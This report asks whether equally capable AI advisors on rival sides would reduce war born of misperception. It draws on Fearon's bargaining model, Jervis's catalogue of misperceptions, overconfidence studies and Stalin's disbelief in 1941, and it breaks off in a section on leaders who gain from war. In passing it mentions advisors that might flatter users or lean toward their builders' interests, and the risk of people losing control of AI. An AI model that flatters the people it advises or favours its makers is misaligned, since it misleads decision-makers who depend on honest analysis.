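# Whether superhuman advisors on both sides would reduce misperception and war between rival states

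## The question, and why informed rivals might still fight

Historians and political scientists blame some wars on bad judgement. A government mistakes a rival's defensive measures for preparations to attack, or expects a short campaign and gets a long one, and ends up in a war that better-informed leaders would have avoided. As AI systems have improved at analysis and forecasting, several writers have suggested that these systems could make such wars rarer by giving leaders better advice. This is hardest to assess when both sides get the better advice, because each leader then faces an opponent whose judgement has also improved.

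In this report, a superhuman advisor is an AI system that analyses, forecasts and plans better than the best human experts, while people still make the decisions. Machines that launch weapons or enforce treaties on their own raise different questions. Advisors are symmetric when both rivals have advisors of about equal quality, whether or not either side knows it.

Misperception is a false belief about a rival's aims, strength or resolve (how much loss a state will accept over what is in dispute), or about how the rival sees one's own state. A state misperceives its neighbour if it concludes that reservists called up for a routine exercise are preparing to invade. Miscalculation is a wrong forecast of what an action will lead to. A government miscalculates if it seizes a disputed island expecting a note of protest and the rival sends a fleet instead. The two errors often occur together, but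 they need not. The government that seized the island may have known exactly how strong its rival was but failed to foresee that a third country would lend the rival its ports.

An unwanted war is one that at least one side would have avoided had it judged the situation correctly. A state that attacks because it wrongly expects an easy victory starts an unwanted war in this sense, even if its generals planned the attack for years and its public supported it.

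### Fearon's bargaining model

Whether correcting leaders' mistakes would prevent war depends on why states fight. Most modern work on that question starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal they both would have preferred, not just that each hoped to gain by fighting.

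A small example shows why such a deal should exist. States A and B dispute a stretch of land that is worth 100 to each of them and that they can divide however they like. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the winner takes all the land. Each side also loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins.

War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A therefore prefers any peaceful share above 50 to fighting. B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both sides, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

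In Fearon's notation, the prize has size 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, 20 in the example, and does not depend on A's strength. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 80 and 100 and stays just as wide. A strong state can demand more, but the weaker one can still make an offer that both prefer to fighting.

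The costs in the formula are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if a war would do only modest damage. Fearon's result needs three assumptions, none of which he thought especially strong. First, there must be some true probability of victory, though the two sides may estimate it differently. Second, neither side must prefer to gamble, so each likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it (he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the prize must be divisible.

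Now suppose B is wrong about its chances. A still correctly puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its chance at 0.7 when it is really 0.4. B now thinks war is worth 60 and will accept nothing less, while A will accept nothing less than 50. Together they want at least 110 out of 100, so there is no longer any settlement that both would accept.

This is mutual optimism, the condition in which the two sides' estimates of their chances in war add up to more than one. Here they add up to 1.3. A little mutual optimism doesn't rule out a deal, because settling spares both sides the costs of war. If those costs are 10 each, some deal is still possible as long as the two estimates total less than 1.2. In Fearon's own example, two parties bargain over $100, and fighting costs each of them $20. If both think their chances are even, each values war at $30, and many splits would satisfy both.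 If both are certain of winning, each demands at least $80, and no split can satisfy them.

A good advisor clearly helps here by lowering B's estimate from 0.7 to 0.4, which restores the range between 50 and 70.

Rivals can also be too pessimistic. If A and B each put their own chances of winning at only 0.4, each will settle for anything above 30, and the range they see runs from 30 to 70. Correcting that shared pessimism narrows the range but cannot close it. In the bare model, two sides with the same correct estimate always have a deal open to them, which is a theoretical basis for hope.

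### How bargaining fails all the same

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states can miss a deal that is available. First, states have private information about their own strength and resolve and have reason to misrepresent it, for instance by bluffing, so one may demand more than the other will concede. Second, they face commitment problems. They may be unable to agree on a deal that both like now because one of them, perhaps the one whose power is growing, would later have reason to break it.

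He admitted a third possibility, that some stakes may be indivisible, but found it less convincing. France and Prussia fell out in 1870 over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. But states can usually add money or some other concession to the bargain, and if that fails they can draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. A coin toss for the throne would spare both countries the war if they could commit to accepting the result, but the loser could fight anyway.

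Scholars before Fearon had usually called a war unwanted when some settlement would have suited both sides, and wanted when none would have. Fearon objected that such a settlement nearly always exists, which would make nearly every war unwanted. This report instead calls a war unwanted when it results from error. Two states can judge everything correctly, including the odds and the likely losses, and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. An advisor that only corrects errors will not prevent such a war.

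Fearon set aside two other kinds of explanation for war. One is that leaders are irrational and misjudge the losses war will bring or how their own actions will lead to it. The other is that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He called the second very important in practice but did not explore it. The difference matters here because good advice may steady an irrational leader, but a selfish one has made no error for it to correct.

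In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. Two crises may look alike in every respect a theorist can name, yet only one ends in war, and explaining why that one did is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, the sensible question is whether advisors would lower the rate of war across many crises, since there may be no good answer to whether they would have stopped a particular war.

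Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and people, and expects them to disagree about the odds partly because they may analyse information in very different ways. This source of disagreement should be weaker between two governments with similar advisors.

### The hopeful argument in five premises

The case for expecting fewer wars under symmetric advisors needs all of the following:

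1. Many wars rest on errors.
2. Better analysis of the available evidence would correct those errors.
3. Leaders would accept the correction.
4. Once both sides judge correctly, they find a deal.
5. Foresight creates no new motive to fight.

The number of wars that better analysis can prevent shrinks at each step. As a made-up example, suppose that 50 of 100 wars rest on an error, that better analysis exposes the error in 30 of those, that leaders believe the analysis in 15, and that the two sides then reach a deal in 12. Although each of these assumptions seems fairly generous, 88 wars remain. If foresight also causes more than 12 wars that would not otherwise have happened, the total number of wars rises.

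The first premise requires that a side would have stayed out of war without the mistakes. Showing that mistakes were made is not enough, because they turn up in the record of any war. Fearon reported that most historians and political scientists who study war thought only a few wars had been unwanted, while in many or perhaps most the leaders had seen war as a costly but worthwhile gamble. That counts against the premise, but less than it seems to, because leaders may think a gamble worthwhile only because they have the odds wrong. A war begun for that reason is unwanted by the definition used here, even if the leaders wanted it at the time.

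The word "available" limits the second premise. Even superb analysis of a rival's published budget and satellite photographs covers only what the rival has not hidden. The fourth premise assumes that the obstacles Fearon identified disappear when beliefs are correct, but commitment problems remain.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook because better knowledge sounds harmless. Suppose A and B have lived for years with a border that gives A 45 and B 55. A believes its chance of winning a war is even, so fighting would be worth 40, and it is content with 45. Then its new advisor shows that its chance is actually 0.6, which makes war worth 50, more than A holds. If B's advisor reports the same thing, B has good reason to give ground, and any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is still possible. The model therefore does not predict war, but it does predict that the two states will renegotiate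 a quiet border under a credible threat of war, and that negotiation could fail.

### Who has voiced the hope, and how firmly

People who suggest that superhuman advisors could reduce misperception and war usually do so in passing and with hedges. In one sentence of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, "might" be less prone to the limits and emotions that distort human decisions, and so reduce conflict from misperception and miscalculation. Their paper as a whole warns against a race to build AGI, which they say could end in a rival's victory, in war, or in people losing control of AI altogether.

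Their note on that sentence lists earlier work, including Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne's 2016 article on strategy in the age of AI, which mainly argued that AI would change how states make strategy and upset existing balances of power, and a 2024 handbook chapter by Amelia Arsenault and Sarah Kreps. Rendall and colleagues cite that chapter again a few pages later for the opposite worry, that two sides might go to war while each believes its chances are good. In another essay, published in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps attributes much of the danger to the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives.

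MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) surveys the challenges that very rapid AI progress could bring. They write that AI social scientists could better anticipate the effects of policy choices, "helping avoid disastrous miscalculations", though they present this only as a possibility and are discussing policy in general. They also expect AI systems to forecast better than the best human forecasters. More ambitiously, they suggest that AI diplomats could broker agreements between rivals that would otherwise fail for lack of time or trust. AI delegates could exchange secrets in a closed negotiation, output the agreed deal and forget the rest, and third-party "treaty bots" could enforce the result.

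These proposals directly address Fearon's two obstacles, private information and commitment. But they require far more of both governments than listening to advice. A state has to hand its secrets to a machine or let a machine bind it, so the proposals fall outside the definition of an advisor. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not offer these proposals as reassurance, and they also warn that a technology explosion could upset the balance of power in a way that triggers war.

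Goldhaber's blog post *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* gives the fullest statement of the symmetric version, in which every government in the world listens to AI advisors. In his scenario, decision-makers understand the current situation and what their moves would lead to. They also know that their rivals are weighing the same advice, and this shared understanding "turns an adversarial game into a cooperation game". His main concern is a race to build ever more capable AI, with sabotage and strikes between the racers, but the reasoning would apply to other rivalries.

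Goldhaber's advisors must be trusted, deserve that trust, and have what he calls shared epistemics, a common foundation that lets different advisors and people trust one another's reasoning. Two rivals could own equally brilliant systems without having that foundation. He also warns that advisors might flatter their users or lean towards the interests of the companies that built them, and that their advice might be so hard to check that nobody can tell whether it is wise. He thinks there is a good chance of making such advisors work but says it is not clear that anyone will.

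Much of the specialist literature focuses on the risks of AI. Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a growing number of studies concentrate on how AI could unsettle relations between nuclear powers, including through miscalculation by machines. Fewer people have worked out the details of the hopeful argument, which is a reason to set it out with some care before judging it.

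### The crystal ball

This hope has a Cold War precedent. In 1983 the six scholars of the Harvard Nuclear Study Group (Albert Carnesale, Paul Doty, Stanley Hoffmann, Samuel Huntington, Joseph Nye and Scott Sagan) published *Living with Nuclear Weapons*. Harvard's president had asked them to lay out the facts for ordinary citizens, according to the Contemporary Thinkers web page *Samuel Huntington*.

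One of their arguments was that nuclear weapons give today's leaders a crystal ball. The European leaders who went to war in 1914 did not know that four years later the German, Austrian and Russian monarchies would be gone and a generation of young men dead. If a crystal ball had shown them 1918, they would surely have drawn back. Everyone knows beforehand what a nuclear war would leave behind, and this makes leaders cautious in a crisis.

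In the bargaining model, the crystal ball corrects a belief about costs. Suppose A and B expect a war to cost each of them 10, when it would really cost each of them 40. They think both sides would prefer a deal to war only if A's share is between 50 and 70. But war is actually worth only 20 to A and nothing to B, so both do better with any division that gives A more than 20. Once they know the true costs, they can settle even if they disagree widely about who would win, as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1.8. If each would lose as much as the whole prize is worth, neither gains by fighting, even if it is certain it would win.

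That makes the argument strong in the case it addresses, and it supports premises 1 and 2 wherever leaders badly underestimate how terrible a war would be. But the nuclear crystal ball shows only ruin, whereas an honest AI advisor would report whatever it found, including, sometimes, that a war would be short and do little harm to the side that started it.

The crystal ball and an advisor's forecast also differ in who can see them. The crystal ball shows a burned city, which needs little interpretation, and each leader knows that the other has seen it. An advisor's forecast is a secret document that ministers can dispute and the rival never reads. The crystal ball's deterrent effect owes a good deal to its being crude and public, qualities that a classified forecast lacks.

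### *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*

*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a blog post that came out of a ten-week summer project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, applies the bargaining model directly to AI forecasting. It covers prediction tools in general, from early-warning systems to analyses of public opinion.

The post first considers whether leaders fight because they have private information about their own strength. If so, better prediction should help. States with reconnaissance satellites have been significantly less likely to get into high-casualty military disputes, which the author takes as weak evidence for this view. The author is not persuaded, because a state wants a better deal as well as to avoid a costly war, and so has reason to defeat the other side's predictions. Military strength and the costs of war are also hard to predict and easy to misrepresent.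 When satellites made the physical world more transparent, states could look for new forms of secrecy and espionage, and they may respond to AI in the same way.

The author concludes from this that between a great power with strong prediction tools and a small power without them, private information should matter less and war should become less likely. Between two great powers, such as the United States and China, the probability of war should not change much. The second case is close to that of symmetric advisors, so this mechanism alone gives the hopeful argument very little support. The author reaches these conclusions without a formal model or test, and a reader who thinks strength has become easier to measure than to fake could reasonably disagree.

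The post itself gives a reason to doubt the optimistic half of the verdict. A great power that can predict a small one's moves can also attack it at lower cost, because small powers are less able to keep changing their behaviour to stay unpredictable. In the running example, if A's cost of fighting falls from 10 to 2, war is worth 58 to A, and the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks to between 58 and 70. A deal is still possible, but it is worse for B and leaves less room for mistakes.

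The author is more hopeful about the cost of war in general. Prediction services will probably favour the defender over the next five to fifteen years. Early warning makes a successful surprise attack less likely, and an attacker who predicts a defender's moves can lose the advantage as soon as the defender starts to randomise. The author notes that the evidence is biased because states publicise their defensive tools and hide their offensive ones.

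It also describes a use for AI that the five premises leave out. Advisors might suggest side payments or links between separate disputes, and cheap monitoring might make short, renewable agreements practical. That would help with premise 4 by turning up deals that human negotiators had missed, even if it corrected no one's beliefs. The author doubts whether rivals would accept the same forecasts. Each might run its own national service and insist on its own results, much as pandemic models became political.

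A reader's comment under the post raises a more basic objection, that leaders often gain from a crisis or even a war whether or not their country wins. A dictator might start a war to silence dissent at home and find that even defeat rallies people around him. An AI system could point this out, the commenter wrote, and he would still make the same decision. The post's author largely agreed, and replied that much would depend on how widely the prediction services spread and whether people trusted them. The dictator in this example accepts all his advisor's corrections and has no mistaken beliefs about the war. He still rejects the peaceful settlements between 50 and 70, because those figures measure his country's gains rather than his own.

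## Which misperceptions better analysis could correct

The second premise of the hopeful argument is that better analysis of the available evidence would correct leaders' mistakes about their rivals, but this is far more plausible for some mistakes than for others. The standard catalogue of such mistakes is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which draws on psychology and diplomatic history to explain how governments misread each other. Jervis had worked out much of it in an earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968).

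### Bad reasoning, psychological need and ambiguous evidence

Some leaders misjudge a rival because they reason badly, for instance by treating three reports from one source as three independent confirmations. Others believe something because they need it to be true, like a minister who has staked his career on a policy and convinces himself it is working. But a leader can also reason well, want only the truth, and still choose the wrong one of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

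A superhuman advisor should correct most bad reasoning. It can also tell a minister that his policy is failing, but this won't remove his need to disbelieve it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the advisor can only give an honest estimate of the odds.

Jervis thought scholars were too quick to blame misperception on bad reasoning. To someone looking with one eye, a nearby golf ball can look the same as a more distant basketball, and nobody would accuse him of distorting the evidence if he guessed wrong. Such cases are rare in everyday vision but common in international politics, where noise and deception obscure the evidence of a rival's intentions. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis saw little difference in how they treated evidence, because each fitted every ambiguous report into what he already believed. If so, copying the people who turned out to be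 right would not give an AI system a better method.

### Old beliefs and vivid memories

People tend to see what they expect. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed subjects some playing cards with the colours reversed, such as red spades. They took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

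Governments do the same with intelligence. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. The course fitted an invasion of Norway equally well, and both countries were surprised when the Germans invaded.

Suppose British officers had put the chance of a breakout at 80% and of an invasion at 20%. The ships would have steered the same course at first under either plan, so the sighting should not have changed those odds. Becoming more confident because of it was a reasoning error that a good advisor would have caught. The correction would have been useful because a 20% chance of invasion is worth preparing for, although the advisor would still have considered a breakout more likely.

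This error is therefore only partly correctable, though an AI system has some advantages. Jervis observed that contrary evidence changes fewer minds when it arrives gradually, because each piece looks small enough to explain away. An AI system can reread all the evidence every morning as if it were new. Jervis also wanted leaders to keep devil's advocates. In 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches rode high in the water on their way to Cuba, a sign of bulky but light cargo that was probably missiles. He thought only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice. Human devil's advocates use resources and cause dissension, whereas an AI system could argue for fifty unpopular theories overnight.

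Some stubbornness is reasonable, however. One odd report isn't a good reason to abandon a belief that has explained a great deal, and there is no formula for how much contrary evidence should be enough.

Leaders also rely too heavily on the last dramatic event they remember. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. He could instead have compared it to a European war of the nineteenth century in which Americans had no stake. According to Jervis, an event comes to mind more easily as a comparison if it was recent, mattered greatly to the country, or involved the leader personally. Anthony Eden had left the British government in the 1930s over his views, and events then proved him right. Jervis thinks this experience probably made Eden quicker to see another Hitler in later opponents such as Egypt's leader, Nasser.

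An advisor could largely correct the error of judging rivals by a few famous cases. Hitler's aggression does not change the odds that a state today faces an aggressor, and an AI system can consult hundreds of past disputes as easily as one. Someone must still decide which of those disputes resemble the present case. An AI system that learned history from what people have written may also have absorbed their preoccupation with a few famous crises.

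### Seeing plans and influence that are not there

Officials know that their own government's policy results from quarrels, compromises and ignored instructions. They see only the result of a rival's policymaking, so they tend to imagine a plan behind it. In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, and grew more suspicious.

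This misperception is also largely correctable, because correcting it doesn't require secret information. Every government has clumsy or disobedient officials, so an advisor only has to assign a fair probability to the possibility that one of them caused an incident. Finding out who ordered a particular incident is much harder. Jervis notes that the Germans and Japanese sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies more effectively.

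Governments also overrate their influence on a rival. They credit their own pressure when it does what they wanted, but attribute harmful actions to its motives or internal politics. For example, American representatives protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions, and when the Bolsheviks changed their position, the Americans believed they had largely caused the change. This belief was flattering, and they knew far more about their own efforts than about anything else that might have influenced the Bolsheviks.

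An advisor can only partly correct a state's tendency to overestimate its influence on a rival. Listing the other pressures on the rival should help, but to measure the effect of the protests, the advisor would have to know what the Bolsheviks would have done without them.

### Failing to see oneself as a threat

In 1950 American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defense, because he thought the Chinese knew the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain it. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, treats this as a typical mistake of statesmen who mean no harm and assume that others know it.

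The mistake is also hard to give up, because correcting it means accepting an unflattering view of one's own country. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, persuaded few of his countrymen when he wrote that to foreigners the empire must look like a sprawling giant with gouty fingers and toes, screaming whenever anyone came near.

An advisor may help more with this misperception than with any other in the catalogue. Much of the evidence concerns a government's own conduct, such as where it has sent its troops, and so is already in its files. Outsiders can often see the problem easily. India clearly understood China's point of view in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, the Indian government saw the attack as unprovoked. An advisor with no national pride could judge its own side's conduct as an outsider would, so the error is largely correctable as a matter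 of analysis.

An advisor can show a government how its actions look from the rival's capital. Jervis thinks states overestimate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it. If he is right, this correction would usually calm tensions and might stop some spirals of hostility before they start. But it can also mislead, because a rival that has reason to be afraid may also be planning an attack. In the 1930s the British believed, too charitably, that fear of encirclement explained much of Germany's hostility.

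### Wishful thinking

In 1968 Jervis doubted that wishful thinking was as common as people believed. The United States badly misjudged the political climate in Cuba in April 1961, the month of the Bay of Pigs landing. He suggested that this apparent wishful thinking may have come from American officials applying a theory that Communist governments are unpopular. When leaders' hopes and expectations conflicted, leaders seemed to follow their expectations. American leaders in the 1960s would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, yet they read ambiguous evidence as showing that it was not.

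By 1988 Jervis was giving psychological need a larger role in explaining misperception. A leader who has committed himself to a policy comes to believe that it will succeed, because otherwise he would have to choose between abandoning an important goal and fighting a bloody war for it. A government that sees little chance of a diplomatic settlement and expects to grow weaker may exaggerate its chance of winning a war now to avoid admitting that its problem has no solution.

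If the trouble in Cuba came from a mistaken theory about Communist governments, evidence could have corrected it. But analysis alone usually won't correct wishful thinking that comes from need. A leader who believes in victory because he cannot bear the alternative did not get that belief from evidence, so better evidence may not change it.

### How overconfident people are, and how easily they improve

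Overconfidence is easier to measure than the other errors. Dominic Johnson and colleagues had 200 volunteers each play a national leader in a computer war game and predict how they would rank (Roxanne Khamsi, *Overconfidence is a disadvantage in war, finds study*, New Scientist, 2006). Players who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted on average that they would finish 60th, while those who avoided war had predicted 75th. With 200 players, the true average must be about 100th, so the players as a whole were overconfident. The players with the highest expectations also tended to do worst.

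The result is consistent with overconfidence leading to war, but doesn't prove that it does. The researchers measured how confident people already were, so a taste for risk could have produced both the high hopes and the attacks. Losing a computer game also has few consequences.

Real officials are overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on surveys of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgements of how likely statements were to be true. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The error was larger for the 90% judgements, which suggests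 that officials are especially prone to believing false claims.

These errors are easy to reduce. Two minutes of training significantly lowered the officials' overconfidence, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything.

In the bargaining model, even a crude correction could make a deal possible. Suppose two general staffs are each 90% sure of winning a war. Their estimates add up to 1.8, well above the limit of 1.2 in the earlier example. An advisor that knew nothing about either army, but knew how often claims made with such confidence are true, might lower both estimates to 57%. They would then add up to 1.14, which is low enough for a deal. The survey did not cover the outcomes of wars, so the right correction for them could be larger or smaller.

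The surveys captured quick intuitions, and considered analysis can look different. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them too cautious. An advisor may therefore add more where leaders go by instinct than where careful staff work already guides decisions. Before the invasion of Iraq, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

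Forecasting tournaments, in which organisers score people's predictions against what later happens, show how good human political judgement can get. The Good Judgment Project recruited more than 2,000 people, collected nearly a million forecasts about international politics, and identified a group of highly accurate "superforecasters". Participants as a whole were moderately overconfident. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

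Combining forecasts also helps. The usual score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one analyst gives a ceasefire a 0.9 chance of holding, another gives it 0.3, and it collapses. They score 0.81 and 0.09, an average of 0.45, while their average forecast of 0.6 scores 0.36. Under this rule, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. But averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. All nineteen groups of officials in the NATO surveys were overconfident, so a government that only pooled its officials' opinions would keep much of that overconfidence.

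### What leaders and analysts look at

Two people can also reach different conclusions about a rival because they look at different evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany's long-term intentions before the Second World War, and how the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration judged the Soviet Union's. Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

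She tested three ideas about what observers treat as evidence. One was that they watch for actions that a state with hostile plans would be reluctant to take, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. Another was that they watch the rival's military forces. Her own idea was that leaders and intelligence services each focus on what their beliefs, experience and jobs make stand out. The cases strongly supported her idea and gave mixed support to the other two.

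Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) describes how, when judging adversaries, leaders relied on their existing beliefs, theories and personal impressions of foreign leaders, while intelligence services concentrated on changes in military capabilities. For example, a president might come home from a summit reassured by his counterpart's manner while his analysts were counting new missiles.

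Yarhi-Milo's work is evidence of selective attention, but not necessarily of error. She did not try to establish who was right, since that would require knowing what German and Soviet leaders intended. An advisor could at least consider both the summit and the missiles in one assessment and explain how much weight it gave each. But it would have few past cases to learn the right weights from, because even historians with open archives often cannot say what a government intended.

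### When an error changes a choice

A state's mistake about a rival's preferences can cause a war only if the state would have acted differently without it, so even a serious mistake may do no harm. Arthur Stein made this point in his article *When Misperception Matters* (1982) and expanded it in *Why Nations Cooperate*.

Suppose A and B are in a crisis, and each can concede or stand firm. If both concede, they compromise, and if both stand firm, they fight. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

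| | B concedes | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Stein uses a game known as deadlock for the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940–41. In this game, A does better by standing firm whether B concedes (4 rather than 2) or stands firm (3 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so they fight. A may wrongly expect B to back down and be surprised by the war, but a correct forecast would not have changed A's choice.

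Now suppose that both states like compromise best.

| | B concedes | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A stands firm** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rival states can each stand firm or concede, and each wants to do whatever the other does. If A knows B's preferences and expects B to concede, A concedes too, and they compromise. But if A wrongly believes that B will stand firm whatever A does, A stands firm, B does the same, and they fight a war that both like less than a compromise. An advisor that correctly judged B's preferences could prevent that war.

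Stein also describes opportunists, which push ahead against a weak rival and back down from a firm one. An opportunist can start an avoidable war by wrongly assuming that its rival will give way rather than fight. Stein cites North Korea's 1950 attack on the South as an example. An opportunist may also hold out too long because it wrongly thinks its rival might give way.

Some misperceptions help prevent war. Stein suggests that if the United States was not prepared to go to war over the missiles in Cuba, Soviet leaders backed down because they mistakenly thought it was. A superhuman advisor in Moscow might have corrected that mistake and made the crisis more dangerous.

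Stein's test is a good one, but more errors meet it than his games suggest. His argument covers errors about what the other side wants, but an advisor can also correct a state's view of what it would gain by fighting. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) includes misjudgments of capabilities and of third states among the errors most directly relevant to war. In the earlier bargaining example, B may have understood A's preferences perfectly, but it refused every deal A could accept because it overrated its own chance of winning.

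### Wars between states that understand each other

Jervis concluded in 1988 that misperception almost always accompanies war. But he cautioned that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so they know little about how often states at peace misread each other. He suspected that states get along more because of routine and constraint than because they perceive each other accurately. If peaceful neighbours misread each other as often as states that go to war, long lists of mistakes before wars are weak evidence that the mistakes caused the wars.

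States can also fight with a fairly clear view of the risks. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. In 1941 Japan's leaders seriously misjudged the United States, believing it would be willing to fight and lose a limited war, but Jervis thinks they might well have attacked even without this mistake. To avoid war they would have had to give up dominating China, and they equated doing so with sacrificing national survival. The United States, for its part, preferred fighting to letting Japan succeed.

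Jervis's discussion of Hitler comes close to imagining advisors on both sides. He argues that a correct view of Hitler would have led Britain and France to go to war much sooner, while they still had the advantage and could have beaten him fairly quickly. If Hitler had understood them, he might have found a way to fight on better terms. Either way there would still have been a war, because both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required.

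## Whether leaders would act on correct advice

The third premise of the hopeful argument is that leaders would accept an advisor's corrections. But a leader may refuse to believe a correct forecast, or may believe it and still choose war because he stands to gain even if his country is harmed.

### Stalin and the warnings of 1941

On 22 June 1941 about three million German soldiers invaded the Soviet Union and caught much of its army unprepared, although warnings had been reaching Joseph Stalin for six months. On 18 December 1940 Hitler had signed the order to prepare the attack, and Soviet military intelligence learned of it before the end of the month. Winston Churchill sent a warning in April. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with friends in the German embassy in Tokyo, sent more in May and June. On 17 June Stalin received a report from a source in German air force headquarters that preparations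 were complete and the attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote on the report, with an obscenity, that the source was spreading disinformation.

Stalin had reasons to doubt the warnings of a German attack. He thought Hitler would not risk a war on two fronts while Britain was still fighting. Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war, so Churchill had a motive to send a warning whether or not it was true. Several reports had named dates in the spring that passed without an attack. Stalin also feared that mobilising would provoke the war he hoped to delay, and he refused when his generals asked in mid-June to put the border troops on alert.

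The Germans exploited these beliefs. They could not hide so large an army, so they spread innocent explanations for it. In one story, the troops were preparing to invade Britain and had gone east to be out of reach of British bombers. In another, Hitler wanted concessions from Moscow and would issue an ultimatum before doing anything. A Latvian journalist in Berlin, whom Soviet intelligence believed to be its own agent, passed on such stories while working for the Germans. The ultimatum story may have been the most harmful, since it implied that Stalin would have time to respond.

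Stalin's officials also had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. The secret police had shot several former heads of military intelligence. In March 1941 the current head, Filipp Golikov, sent Stalin a description of a German plan of attack that closely resembled the real one. Golikov then concluded that documents predicting war that spring were probably British or even German disinformation.

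### What a better advisor could have changed

A superhuman advisor would have noticed that Churchill's motives were no reason to doubt a source in Berlin. It could also have explained that it proved little when predicted attack dates had passed, because the attack might only have been postponed. And unless someone had trained it to do so, it would have had no reason to add a reassuring conclusion to an alarming report.

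The advisor would have had more trouble with the deception. Suppose it thought a surprise attack and an ultimatum equally likely. The massed troops fitted either plan equally well, so counting more divisions would not have moved its estimate from 50%. The course of the German ships off Norway a year earlier had been similarly ambiguous. The advisor might never have become certain before the attack began.

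Stalin did not need to be certain of a German attack to take precautions against one. The Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day of the invasion, many of them on the ground. A 50% chance of attack would have justified dispersing and camouflaging the aircraft, which would have looked much less like mobilisation than moving armies to the border. An advisor that took Stalin's fear of provoking Hitler seriously could have looked for precautions like these, and he might have accepted them without changing his mind about Hitler.

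Persuading Stalin that an attack was coming would have been harder. The advisor would have drawn on the same spies, including Richard Sorge, and a leader who thinks Sorge is lying has little reason to trust a machine's summary of his reports. Stalin might also have wondered whether the advisor's builders were loyal.

Even if Stalin had believed every warning, there would probably still have been a war, though a less disastrous one for his army. Hitler had already decided to attack, and he expected a quick victory. Germany's underestimate of the Soviet army is more likely to have caused the war than Stalin's disbelief. German planners had expected about 200 Soviet divisions, but by August they had counted 360. An advisor might have exposed that mistake beforehand, but Hitler was no easier to persuade than Stalin. In April his ambassador to Moscow told him in person that the Soviet Union did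 not intend to attack Germany, and Hitler invaded anyway.

### Leaders who gain from war

Both dictators had false beliefs for an advisor to correct. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) shows how a leader with no false beliefs can still choose a war that is bad for his country. In its model, the leaders of two countries know each other's wealth and the odds of victory. War costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's.

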